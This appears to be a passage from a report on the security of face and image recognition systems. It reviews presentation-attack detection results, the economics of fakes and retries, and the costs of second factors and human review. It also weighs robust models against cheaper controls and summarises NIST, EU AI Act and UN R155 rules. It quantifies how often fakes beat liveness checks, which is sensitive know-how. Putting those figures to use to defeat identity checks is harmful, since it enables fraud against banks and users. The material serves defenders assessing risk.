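Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) report the largest independent results on faces in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. They tested 82 programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and videos, covering nine types of fake, and 21,000 genuine ones. They note that attackers can draw on "an open-ended set" of fakes. They named only the types that several developers' programs detected well and kept the others secret.

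The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation attack in still pictures. The first column suits operators that tolerate few false alarms, such as border authorities, and the second suits those that tolerate few missed attacks, such as banks.

| Type of fake | Attacks missed when 1% of honest users are flagged | Honest users flagged when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
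| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

The best program differs from row to row, so no single program achieved all these results. Some types of fake defeated every program fairly often. If a fake passes 13% of the time and tries are independent, an attacker allowed five tries has about a 50% chance of getting past the liveness check. The programs did worse at catching people hiding their identity. With 1% of honest users flagged, the best program missed 62% of type 4 fakes.

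Adding the scores of four good programs gave better results than using the best single program for every type of impersonation attack. Many programs also did better with video than with a still picture.

The developers could have prepared for all these fakes, since every type had been publicly described, but their programs had only ordinary colour images to work with. Ngan and colleagues did not test depth or infrared cameras, checks that ask the user to move, or injection attacks. The programs date from early 2023, so the figures don't measure what products can do at the end of 2026.

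### Fewer tries and a second factor

Limiting tries is one of the cheapest defences, and it sharply cut the attacker's margin in the invented example of an attack with a 2% success rate. The limit has to count every attempt, including cancelled ones, which Chen and He used to keep guessing on Android phones.

A strict limit on failed attempts locks out honest users who keep failing for reasons such as wet hands or worn fingertips. It also lets anyone lock the owner out by failing on purpose. Phones can use a limit of five because owners can reliably unlock them with the passcode instead.

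A second factor, such as a registered phone or a security key, means the attacker must succeed twice. In the same example, if only one target in 20 has also lost control of the second factor, the chance of success per target with five tries falls from 9.6% to about 0.5%, and the attacker loses about €14 on each. But an attacker who can tell in advance which targets have lost control of both factors will attack only those. The margin is still €168, but the attacker has to find about 600 potential victims to get the 30 targets needed to break even. A second factor gives no protection if the thief already holds it, as when a stolen phone receives the bank's codes. Honest users also have another device to buy, carry and replace, and people who share a phone or have none may lose access.

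Developers can also shorten the time an attack stays useful by changing the model. The refined attack in the earlier example cost €20,000 to develop and earned €1,328 per target, so it needed 16 targets to break even. If the developers change the model after ten targets, the attacker loses €6,720. This works only if the new model doesn't make the same mistakes, and attacks on images often transfer from one model to another.

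### Delays, reviewers and unequal rejection

A bank can reduce V by holding the first large payment from a new account for a few days. In the invented example, each success costs the attacker an average of €250 in attempts, so further attacks stop being profitable once the bank recovers 87.5% of the €2,000. The delay inconveniences someone paying a deposit on a flat, and delaying payments can't protect a door or a car, where the harm is immediate.

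Human reviewers can catch mistakes that software misses, such as a man's selfie submitted with a woman's passport, but most of the people they review will be honest. If a service has a million honest applicants and 1,000 fraudsters, a detector that flags 1% of honest applicants and 93% of fraudsters would send reviewers 10,000 honest applicants and 930 fraudsters. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 900 hours. Reviewers who see about eleven honest people for every fraudster may also start approving cases out of habit.

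False alarms may be more common for some groups than for others. Ngan and colleagues set each program to flag about 3% of white men, then compared the rates for other groups by race and sex. The differences varied from program to program, and there was no obvious pattern of one group always doing worse. A buyer therefore has to test the particular product on the people who will use it, rather than rely on an industry average.

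Retries can widen the relative gap between groups. If a check wrongly rejects 3% of one group and 6% of another, and tries are independent, it rejects 0.09% and 0.36% twice, so a twofold difference becomes fourfold. When the cause is permanent, such as a scar or a cheap phone camera, retries hardly help. Instructions to blink or turn the head also exclude some disabled people unless the service offers another route. Fraudsters can use that route too, so it needs equally good checks.

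A company can raise q by keeping the images from accepted applications and searching them for the same face under several names. Thieves may want these images, and the more the company keeps, the more often the search will link two strangers who look alike.

### Can cheaper controls replace a robust model?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should improve the system around the model before trying to make the model itself robust. They suggest requiring users to provide a payment card or security key, adding hand-written rules, retraining perhaps every quarter, and checking random decisions by another method. A service can also return only "match" or "no match", which gives the attacker less information than a score. To protect a voice login, they would accept calls only from registered devices. In the Shanghai tax case, they would have registered taxpayers in person and given each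 a cryptographic key.

The best argument for these controls is that many of them can stop plain fakes, such as a bought mask, as well as calculated inputs. It also matters how much the attacker knows about the model. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge.

Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures strengthen the economic case. The original break-even calculation assumed that a robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs, but the best one errs on 24.7% of attacked pictures. If the best ordinary model fails on every attack, and h and k are again the share of inputs that are attacks and the relative cost of a successful one, the two models are equally good when:

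(1 − h) × 0.059 = k × h × 0.753

The left side is the harm from the robust model's additional mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the right side is the harm it prevents by stopping attacks. With k = 1, the robust model is worth using only if at least 7.3% of all inputs are attacks. With k = 100, about one input in 1,300 is enough. These figures are for small pictures of animals and vehicles, so a bank would need to measure its own. They also cover only attacks that change pixels slightly.

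The main argument against relying on outside controls is that attackers can defeat them too. The man arrested in Murcia allegedly had hundreds of phone lines, so requiring a registered number would hardly have stopped him. Restricting queries doesn't stop someone who buys a phone or a car and studies its software at home.

Many of the controls also assume that someone is asking for access. A person avoiding recognition by a police camera isn't requesting anything from the system, so there is no login to protect or payment to delay. When a car approaches a false stop sign, there is no time for human review. The outside controls for cars are different, such as sensor fusion or a stored map of speed limits. Raff and colleagues themselves make exceptions for governments and banks.

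Banks should put the cheaper controls first for logins and remote checks, because these address the frauds criminals are known to commit. The model's reliability matters more in a car, but training it against tiny pixel changes is a poor substitute for testing it with stickers, posters and false lidar points.

### What the law requires in December 2026

US federal agencies follow NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, and many private companies copy them. The 2025 edition allows a biometric login only together with a physical device that the user has registered. The false match rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better. After five consecutive failed tries, or ten with presentation attack detection, the system must slow the user down. Services that check identity remotely must also take measures against injected and forged media, and must have their recognition software independently tested,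 including on different demographic groups. Together, these rules affect p, n and the second factor. However, the limit on false matches does not limit how often a good fake succeeds.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against attacks such as adversarial examples, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The measures must fit the risk, but the article sets no maximum success rate for attacks. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

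These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products.

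Even then, Article 15 will not cover many of these targets. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems includes identification at a distance, such as a police search for faces in a crowd, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Phone locks and banks' selfie checks will usually be excluded for this reason. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly either.

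The main security rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, which has covered all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and approval for each type of vehicle. It must assess and reduce the risks, test its measures, monitor cars in use for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The regulation does not require tests with altered signs, projected pedestrians or lidar pulses, so protection against these attacks depends on how seriously the manufacturer and the approval authority take the risk. The regulation does not cover the robotaxis in San Francisco, because the United States does not apply it.
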